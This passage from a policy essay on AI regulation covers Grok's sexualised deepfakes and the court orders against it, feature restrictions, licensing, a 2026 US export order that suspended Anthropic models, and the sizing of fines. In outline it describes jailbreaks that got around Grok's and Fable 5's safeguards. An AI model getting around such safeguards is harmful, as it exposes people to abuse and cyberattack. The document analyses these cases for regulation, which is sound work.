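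Desmarais's *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* reports that on 20 January Grok refused a journalist's request for a sexual image, with a message that xAI had blocked such content. A regulator that checked compliance with a single request would have concluded that the block worked. In June WIRED still found sexualised fakes of famous women on Grok, and xAI removed the links the magazine had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

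### The British and European investigations

Ofcom had little power over Grok's website under the Online Safety Act. The Act generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok, and could only consider whether xAI properly checked users' ages for access to pornography.

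In February and March, Ofcom tested X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. From the evidence it gathered, Ofcom found that accounts that had not proved their age could access some pornography on X. That problem had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to whether X protects people in the UK from illegal content, setting aside the duties to protect children from harmful content without making any finding on them. In its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom promises a further update before the end of the year.

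The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. X must produce a special risk report on Grok, and the Commission also widened a December 2023 case about how X recommends posts (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission has yet to decide the case, but it may impose interim measures if X does not change enough, or settle the case by accepting commitments from X. Vergnolle found that one of X's risk reports had called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

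The Digital Services Act has the same gap as the British act. AI Forensics pointed out in January that it did not cover Grok's website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the harmful function available through them.

Since 2 December, the EU's AI Act has closed much of this gap by banning systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and general ones put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Grok could therefore stay on the market if its filters were good enough, so the second part of the ban is a legal restriction on a feature. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft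 guidelines until 8 January 2027.

On the day the ban began, Mantzarlis and a colleague could still open nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites from Germany and Italy. That was too early to judge enforcement fairly. The sites' main safeguard was a checkbox where users confirm they have consent, and it will take time to learn whether a regulator considers that reasonable.

### A court order against Grok

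A Dutch court acted faster than either regulator. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre that works against online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were too slow. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court prohibited the companies from generating or distributing images that wholly or partly undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. The order was the first binding European injunction of its kind against an AI image generator.

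X told the court about the limits it had already introduced. According to The Record, the judge accepted that X had done some work but found it unclear whether the changes were effective. In practice, this meant X had to prove that its restriction worked.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order bars X, as a fallback, from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people can still use it to make the forbidden images, and requires both companies to tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied. A company that does not comply faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

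The court protected people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives and so cannot offer the function anywhere in the world. If that reading is right, the order applies worldwide because it depends on where the victim lives instead of where the user is, and X could not comply just by geoblocking users in the Netherlands. Courts in other countries may object to a Dutch judge setting the rule for them.

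The order is less clear about how xAI must prove compliance. A letter to the claimant describes what xAI has done but does not measure how often the filter fails. Later reports of sexualised images from Grok do not settle whether xAI broke the order, because none establishes that the people shown live in the Netherlands.

In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court for a similar order, which would require xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

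### When the lost feature was a relationship

Few people will miss the ability to undress strangers in images, but restricting a feature that users value can have a different result. One example is Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. In early February 2023 Italy's Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. At about the same time, Luka stopped Replika from engaging in erotic role play with users everywhere. It is unclear whether the order prompted the change.

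The app kept running and users kept their conversations, losing only one function, but many felt they had lost a partner. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three co-authors found that users believed their companion's identity had changed. The more strongly they believed this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. In the same research, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

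People who join a study about their AI companion, or post about it online, are probably more attached to it than the average user, and grief in the weeks after a change does not show lasting harm. Still, the finding casts doubt on the assumption that a narrower measure always hurts less. A complete but temporary shutdown of Replika might have upset some users less than finding that their companion seemed like someone else.

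Providers have tended to remove the function for children. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after lawsuits from parents whose children had come to harm. Until then, it limited teenagers to two hours a day. Such limits could affect many young people. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, about half said they used AI companions at least a few times a month.

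The case for limits is stronger with children, because the attachment may itself be the harm. Abruptly cutting off access can still be dangerous for a teenager who confides in nobody else, and some teenagers will lie about their age or move to an app with fewer safeguards. A regulator therefore needs to find out where these users went, for example by asking schools, helplines and rival apps, rather than measure success by the fall in under-age accounts.

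An order against an AI companion's sexual or manipulative behaviour should leave the character's name, memory and manner alone wherever it can. The provider should tell users beforehand what will change and why, and that a regulator made the decision, so that they do not take a refusal from the companion as a rejection. If erotic content is lawful for adults and the problem is that children can reach it, an effective age check would fix the problem with much less harm than removing the content for everyone.

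### Drafting the order

Suppose a regulator wants to stop an image tool from undressing people. X's limits and the Dutch order suggest what a better text would need to contain. An invented order might read like this:

1. From 1 March the provider must not let its service produce a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part absent from the original photo, or that shows the person in a sexual act, unless that person has given verified consent. No exception applies to children.
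2. This covers the website, the apps, accounts on other platforms, the API, cloud hosts that the provider supplies, and any model that replaces the present one.
3. On each route, a tester will send 3,000 forbidden requests and 1,000 lawful ones. The provider passes if no forbidden image appears and the service refuses no more than 20 of the lawful requests.
4. The regulator will appoint the tester, and the provider will pay for the work but not choose the requests.
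5. The tester will repeat the test every three months and whenever the provider changes the image model. The regulator will review the order on 1 September.

The definition in the first clause borrows from a Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026. The law barred companies from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part the original photo did not, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). An appeals court has since blocked the law, and a drafter in the United States would have to study why. The definition is practical because a tester can compare two pictures, whereas the term "revealing clothing" leads to arguments about garments such as leotards.

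A narrow definition leaves out some real harm. A picture of a woman in a bikini at her desk shows no intimate body part, and AI Forensics argues that editing out a Muslim woman's hijab also causes harm. A regulator can add underwear and swimwear to the definition, but the filter will then refuse more requests from clothes shops. The choice depends on how many lawful users the regulator is prepared to inconvenience, and it can use the lawful requests in the test to measure the effect on them. Those requests should come from people who depend on the tool, such as swimwear sellers, dermatologists and breast cancer charities.

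The second clause matters most. If X's limits had covered every route in January, people could not have switched to Grok's website. The API and cloud hosts need particular care, since a software company's customers may use the function under another name. The provider can apply the filter on its own servers without cutting off those companies.

The figure of 3,000 requests comes from a standard calculation. If a tester sends *n* forbidden requests at random and none gets through, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. That means below 1% after 300 requests and below 0.1% after 3,000. A 1% limit would still let many requests through. With a 1% chance each time, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of getting the picture, and if 100,000 people a day asked once each, 1,000 would succeed. The test should also include rewordings and known tricks, because on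 9 January CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to identify two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material.

Requiring zero failures also has a drawback, because a provider that fears failing will overcomply by setting its filter to refuse anything doubtful or by removing image editing from the country altogether. The limit on refused lawful requests is there to restrain this. For a less serious harm, the regulator could allow a few failures. One failure in about 475 requests still supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

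The tester needs legal protection and accounts that the provider cannot recognise, like those Ofcom used in its own audit. Mantzarlis and his colleague tried ten undressing sites with an AI-generated face to avoid abusing a real person's photo. None of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. But a filter that looks for real people might treat an invented face differently, so they suggest a legal safe harbour in which testers could use photos donated for the purpose. Tests for child abuse images need explicit permission from the state, because making such an image is a crime whatever the motive. The British government proposed a scheme for authorised testers in November 2025.

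In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would meet numerical targets for handling reports of illegal hate and terror content, and supply performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom (2026)). These promises cover moderation, not image generation, but they make it harder for X to argue that numerical targets are unworkable.

The review should examine the method of restriction and leave the prohibition itself in place, since undressing people without their consent will still be unacceptable in September. A filter that suits one model may block too little on the next, or far more than it needs to. The order should also state what happens if nobody acts by the review date. When the feature harms people outside the service, as with Grok, the restriction should continue until the provider passes the test. When users value the feature and the evidence of harm is thin, as with some companion chatbots,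 the restriction should lapse unless the regulator gives reasons for renewing it.

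## Licences and their conditions

Regulators usually restrict a feature after it has done harm. A licence lets them set duties in advance, as conditions of the provider's permission to operate, release or export its product.

A licence also requires the provider to show that it meets the conditions before it can sell, whereas without one the regulator must usually show that a product breaks the law before it can stop sales. Governments license medicines, airliners and banks in this way, but neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires a licence to release a general AI model. China comes closer, because since August 2023 it has made companies that offer chatbots to the public pass a security assessment and register with the state.

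Revoking a provider's licence has the same effect on its customers as blocking the service. A regulator that fears harming them will hesitate to revoke it, and the provider knows this. The most useful conditions are therefore ones the regulator can enforce while the service keeps running.

### Duties before release and reports afterwards

Nobody depends on a model until the provider releases it. If a regulator delays the release for a month so that government testers can try to get weapon-making instructions out of the model, a company that makes software for dental practices loses nothing it has built. If the regulator acts a year after release, it may stop thousands of products from working. A delay still leaves people without the model for a month, which matters most when they would have used it for defence, such as finding security flaws before criminals do.

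Testers won't catch everything, because users invent new tricks and providers keep changing their products. So a licence can also require reports after release. It might give the provider 72 hours to tell the regulator about a serious misuse or a failed safeguard.

The most useful report for sparing bystanders would be a quarterly count of customers in each group, with the names of the cloud hosts that resell the model and an emergency contact at each critical operator. A regulator that already has this information can estimate the harm of a measure in a day, instead of phoning hospitals after the service has gone down. The provider also has less reason to exaggerate its figures before a dispute than during one.

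### How a fine and monitors replaced the ban on ZTE

The United States tried the all-or-nothing approach on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and mobile network equipment. In 2017 ZTE admitted shipping American technology to Iran and lying to investigators, and it paid $892 million. The Commerce Department held a further penalty in reserve, a denial order that would forbid anyone to supply ZTE with American goods, software or technology. ZTE promised to discipline the staff involved. It dismissed four senior employees but paid 35 others their full bonuses, and told the department that it had punished those 35. In April 2018 the department activated the order for seven years.

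American firms supplied roughly a quarter of ZTE's components, and on 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Companies that had broken no rule also suffered. Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts maker of optical parts, had earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE the year before and lost about a third of its market value in a day. Phone networks in several countries relied on ZTE for repairs, but the department waited until July to give permission, for one month, to keep existing networks and phones working.

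By then the department had agreed to replace the ban. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and placed another $400 million in escrow with a third party, which the government could take if ZTE broke the new terms. It replaced its board and senior managers. For ten years, it also had to accept and pay for a compliance team that the department chose. The department lifted the ban on 13 July and kept a new denial order in reserve.

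The second design moved the burden from ZTE's customers and suppliers to its shareholders. ZTE lost almost 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in 2018. But the case does not clearly show that the second design was better, because President Trump had publicly said he wanted ZTE back in business during trade negotiations with China.

The escrow also gave the department a more credible threat. The department had imposed a denial order but retreated within three months, which made a second order less believable. It could take the $400 million without stopping any phone networks, so that threat was easier to carry out.

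An AI regulator could use the same combination. A monitor inside the provider could read its safety tests, interview engineers and check that a promised filter was running, then report to the regulator. The provider should pay the monitor but have no say in who is appointed, since a monitor who hopes for more work from the company may go easy on it.

### Limits on growth

In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, punished Wells Fargo without closing it to customers. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. On 2 February the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had held at the end of 2017, but let it go on taking deposits and making loans. Before the Fed would lift the cap, the bank had to write plans for better oversight and risk control, get the Fed to approve them,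 carry them out and undergo an outside review.

Wells Fargo's shares fell 9% on the first trading day after the Fed capped the bank's assets in 2018. When the Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, the bank was about the same size as in 2018, while JPMorgan Chase had grown from $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion in assets. Most depositors probably never noticed the cap, but the bank had to choose whom to serve, and it turned away some of the companies that rushed to deposit cash in 2020. In April 2020 the Fed changed the cap to exclude emergency loans to small businesses.

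The bank's executives had hoped to satisfy the Fed in about a year, but it took more than seven. Part of the reason must be that "effective" oversight is a matter of judgement, whereas in 2023 the Garante gave OpenAI a list of things to provide, such as a notice and a form. A cap also hurts customers so little that the regulator comes under little pressure to end it.

South Korea used a growth limit on the Chinese AI provider DeepSeek. After the country's privacy regulator objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, the company agreed to remove its app from South Korean app stores from 15 February 2025. An estimated 1.2 million South Koreans had used DeepSeek in one week in January. People who already had the app kept it, and the website stayed open. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent, including text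 users typed, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and returned to the stores on 28 April, after 72 days.

No licence was involved, and DeepSeek technically volunteered. But a licence could contain the same limit, which would give the regulator leverage over the provider. If 3% of a provider's customers leave every month for ordinary reasons and a freeze stops it from replacing them, it has 0.97<sup>*t*</sup> of its customers left after *t* months, or 83% after six months and 69% after a year. Customers who want to stay lose nothing. In a fast-growing market, the provider also loses all its potential growth.

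A freeze doesn't protect existing users. DeepSeek stopped sending users' text to the ByteDance affiliate only on 10 April, so existing users were apparently exposed for nearly eight weeks after the freeze began, and the regulator could only advise them to be careful about what they typed. A freeze would also have done little for the women whose photos Grok altered, because existing users were making the images. Freezes suit breaches that the provider can fix and that grow with the number of users, and they work more by pressuring the provider than by directly restricting the breach.

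A freeze on new customers needs careful drafting when the provider sells through an API. A dental software company that is already a customer should be able to sign up another dental practice, but the provider might then bring in new business through existing resellers. A regulator can address this by freezing new direct accounts and limiting how fast each existing customer's use may grow, say by 20% a quarter.

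### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States does license exports, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used that power against Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose filters passed certain requests, including many about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms already had access to Mythos through the programme for these organisations in early June.

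At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required an individual licence before the company could export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

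Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

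A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted the approved organisations, which were named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 organisations were approved, including federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

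### Why the order reached everyone

A provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these shows nationality. From these details, a French engineer living in Chicago looks the same as an American living there. Even a passport would not always show whether a customer counts as foreign under US export rules, because the rules generally do not count permanent residents as foreign.

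Business customers were even harder to sort. When a software company's program calls a model, the provider sees the company's requests but not the person typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised clients to trace which of their foreign staff could reach the two models through internal tools. Some businesses had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, so they could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

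A quick check would not have protected Anthropic. Suppose that a provider has 10 million users, a tenth of them foreign, and its check recognises foreigners 99% of the time. The check would still let through 10,000 foreigners, and each could be an offence. A company facing criminal charges will shut everyone out, as a bank refuses a lawful payment it can't be sure about. An order that covers only some users will therefore cut off all of them if the provider can't identify those users by the deadline, accurately enough to avoid the penalty.

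The department could have restricted access by country, which Anthropic already had data on. The regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia. A provider can refuse connections and payment cards from particular countries within hours. Some users would have got through with VPNs, but many allied users would have kept access. The department could also have promised not to prosecute a provider that ran a specified check in good faith, or given Anthropic a few days to reconnect American companies whose identity it could confirm.

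A licence can require the provider to be ready to carry out narrow orders. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. Asking every user for a passport would be a heavy burden, and few orders will need to distinguish users by nationality. It would make more sense to require the provider to show once a year that it can separate its users by country, type of customer and function. The regulator would then know, before writing an order, which orders the provider could carry out narrowly.

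### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. The administration's public reason was that hostile actors might "jailbreak" the models, using unusual instructions to get round their safeguards. Anthropic itself had judged the Mythos models' ability to find security flaws too risky for general release, so an effective jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given that ability to anyone with an account.

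The government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic did not mention that code on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company objected that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

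Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported on 30 June that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If that is right, the order kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

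Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market. But it reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

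Officials did not have all this evidence on the evening of 12 June. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of the model's capabilities, strangers would have had a tool that Anthropic ranks above all but the most skilled human security experts. IAPP reports that a senior White House official told Politico the government had turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Bove, also citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Stopping a model for a few days to assess a flaw's severity seems defensible, but eighteen days is harder to justify, because a comparison with rival models would probably have taken a day or two.

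The eventual fix was a feature restriction. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also catches more of programmers' harmless requests. The department could have ordered a feature restriction on 12 June by telling Anthropic to refuse all security questions until the filter was ready, and left Fable 5 running for other work. That would not have helped if the safeguards had been failing in general, but nobody has published evidence that they were.

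Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models that matter for national security, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These promises look much like licence conditions, but no statute backs them. The company's earlier disagreement with the department presumably gives it a reason to keep them.

### Whether answering a question is an export

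The department could impose these controls only if using a model from abroad counts as an export. A chip sold abroad crosses a border, but when someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and only the question and answer cross. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the law on this as unsettled.

In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over technology or source code, is not an export. All three opinions were still on its website when the law firm Mayer Brown published *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never before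 treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers may count as exports. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which can include software for cyberattacks. An analysis on Lawfare, a site about national security law, accepts that this definition arguably covers some of a model's outputs. A reply that contains working attack code might then be an export, while a reply that corrects someone's French would not. On this view, a ban on all foreign use is justified only if the filters do not work, so the legal question depends on the same evidence as the security question.

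The form of the order was also unusual. The department regularly sends companies private notices, known as "is informed" letters, that they need a licence for particular sales. It has done this for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, usually naming specific buyers, and public rules often follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked on 18 June whether the department had skipped a public notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

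### The customer who sued

Anthropic chose to negotiate, so it was a customer that challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, California, makes software for lawyers to draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond three federal statutes.

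Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is hard to believe in full, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still available. Legion argued more persuasively that it could not win back competitive ground lost during the suspension, although rivals that used Fable 5 had lost access too. The model's short time on the market probably limited the damage. If the department had withdrawn a model that firms had spent a year building on, far more customers would have been harmed.

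Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court has answered that question. A short order can easily escape review because it ends before a judge can rule, leaving the customer with nothing to ask for. Customers can't rely on the provider to raise the question either, since it may be better off settling quickly.

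The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the two models. Stopping allied testers from looking for jailbreaks undermines the order's security purpose. A short list of exempt testers in the first letter would have let the institute continue its work.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary" scheme under which developers could let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". On the day of the signing, a scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned that the scheme could still become a gatekeeping regime that favours established companies, according to ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security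 Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, whose names were shared with the government. That day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a "de facto involuntary" system of approval. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. It completed the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it, and the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

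Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, has made the charge most fully. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one, since the government decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it. The administration had still not published the framework when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for *Lawfare* in October, and he pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

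The charge seems largely right about June and July. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". But two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a permanent system, and leading developers have released several stronger models since. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government asked for little or the companies privately gave it what it wanted.

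Even so, the informal approach was better for OpenAI's customers than the export order was for Anthropic's. OpenAI's customers waited twelve days for something they had never had, while Anthropic's lost a model they were using. This difference is an argument for review before release, with or without a statute.

The secrecy, however, leaves much more room for abuse. Conner imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a model and refuses it to the other, or delays one company while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. Suspicion was already strong in Anthropic's case because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A federal judge ruled that step illegal in August, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The export order may have had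 nothing to do with that dispute, but a published standard would have made it much easier to tell.

### The case for a formal regime

Dependent businesses would gain the most from published rules. Today a firm deciding whether to build on an American model can't find out what would cause the government to withdraw it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals "almost vibes-based". If the rules were public, the firm could judge the risk and prepare a substitute.

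Conner proposes that Congress let the executive temporarily restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to override the decision. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Its support deserves some scepticism, because a large company can afford requirements that would keep smaller competitors out.

The main weakness of formal licensing, for the people it is meant to spare, is that it can reduce the number of providers. If only three remain, customers have fewer substitutes, and each later order against one of the three does more harm. Limiting the licence to the most capable models would reduce this effect, but someone has to decide which models those are. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but developers can improve a model afterwards without crossing a threshold based on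 it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues for using such a threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do and checks for changes after training.

A statute would give companies and customers a rule to rely on in court, though the risk of political favouritism would remain because officials would still apply it. It could also require a judge to hear the case within days, and let a customer continue the case after access returns so that later customers know the law.

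The most sensible approach would make it harder for the regulator to restrict a model as more people come to depend on it. Before release, the regulator could hold a model back on fairly modest evidence, within a fixed time limit, because few people would lose anything. After release, it should have to show a more serious danger, and it should prefer a filter, a monitor or a freeze on new customers to withdrawing the model. This would also give the provider a reason to raise its doubts with the testers early.

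Open-weight models fit this pattern badly, because after release there is no service to restrict and nobody can recall the copies. Permission before publication is almost the only licence condition that could work on them, but it is also the one most open to legal challenge in the United States, where the First Amendment strongly disfavours requiring government approval to publish. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way.

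## Fines and the personal liability of executives

Blocks, feature limits and revoked licences all change what customers can use. A fine takes money from the provider's owners, and a personal penalty falls on one manager, so a dental practice's AI assistant can keep answering patients. But the provider may also continue the breach unless the people who run it expect to lose more from it than they gain.

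### How large a fine has to be

Economists put this as a condition. A fine deters a breach when

F × p > G

where F is the fine, p is the chance that the provider ends up paying it, and G is what the provider gains from the breach.

In a hypothetical case, a provider can earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model six weeks early, without a safety test that the law requires. The regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, then a 70% chance of proving the breach, and then a 70% chance of winning the appeal. The provider therefore has about a 25% chance of paying the fine, which has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. A fine equal to the $50 million gain would have an expected cost of only about $12.5 million.

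A fine must be larger if it is paid later. If a provider can earn 10% a year on its money, a $200 million fine due in three years costs it only about $150 million in today's terms. The regulator would have to charge about $266 million to have the same effect as an immediate $200 million fine. Such delays are normal, and Ofcom's long investigation of X is one example.

A provider in breach may also face lawsuits and lose customers, which adds to the deterrent effect of a fine. A regulator can also reduce the provider's gain by ending the breach early. Nobody, including the provider, knows these numbers well, so the condition is more useful for spotting a fine that is far too small than for setting one exactly.

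Doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed to deter a violation. The people most likely to know that a provider skipped a test are its own staff, so protecting those who report it raises the chance of detection at little expense. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models, originally had a section protecting their employees and contractors, but the legislature removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). General employment law may still protect some of them.

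### The current ceilings

The table applies the main ceilings to an invented provider with $20 billion a year in worldwide revenue.

| Law | Highest fine | For the $20bn provider |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $600m |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35m, whichever is higher | $1.4bn |
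| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18m, whichever is greater | $2bn, if all its revenue qualifies |
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | $1m, then $3m |

The European ceilings are high enough to deter the early release in the example. The Commission can impose the 3% fine only if it finds that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A higher ceiling applies to banned practices, such as undressing people in photos, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

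The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. The EU's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and it can order corrective measures or, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal. The dialogues should help dependent businesses, because a provider that fixes a fault at this stage has no reason to interrupt service. They also let the provider keep any benefit it gets from the fault while talks continue.

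The American ceilings are far too low to deter the violation in the example. A $1 million fine with a 25% chance of being paid has an expected cost of $250,000, or 0.5% of the gain. New York's ceilings were $10 million and $30 million until the legislature cut them by 90% to bring them closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the law now covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that enforcement starts in January 2027. For these companies, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

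California's legislature had earlier considered a bill that tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the penalties at up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $50 million and $150 million. The larger figure is less than the $200 million in the example, but of the same order of magnitude.

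There is a reasonable case for the low caps. Many of the duties in the two state laws concern publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and a provider gains little by filing a plan a month late. A $1 million fine and some bad publicity may be enough to deter failures like these. New York's financial regulator can also charge up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failures in a disclosure programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. But a provider that hides a serious incident in the week before a big launch has far more to gain, and the same cap applies. Much of the caps' effect will depend on how courts count violations, so a drafter who has to accept a low cap should at least specify whether each day, or each model, counts as a separate violation.

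### Whether customers pay the fine

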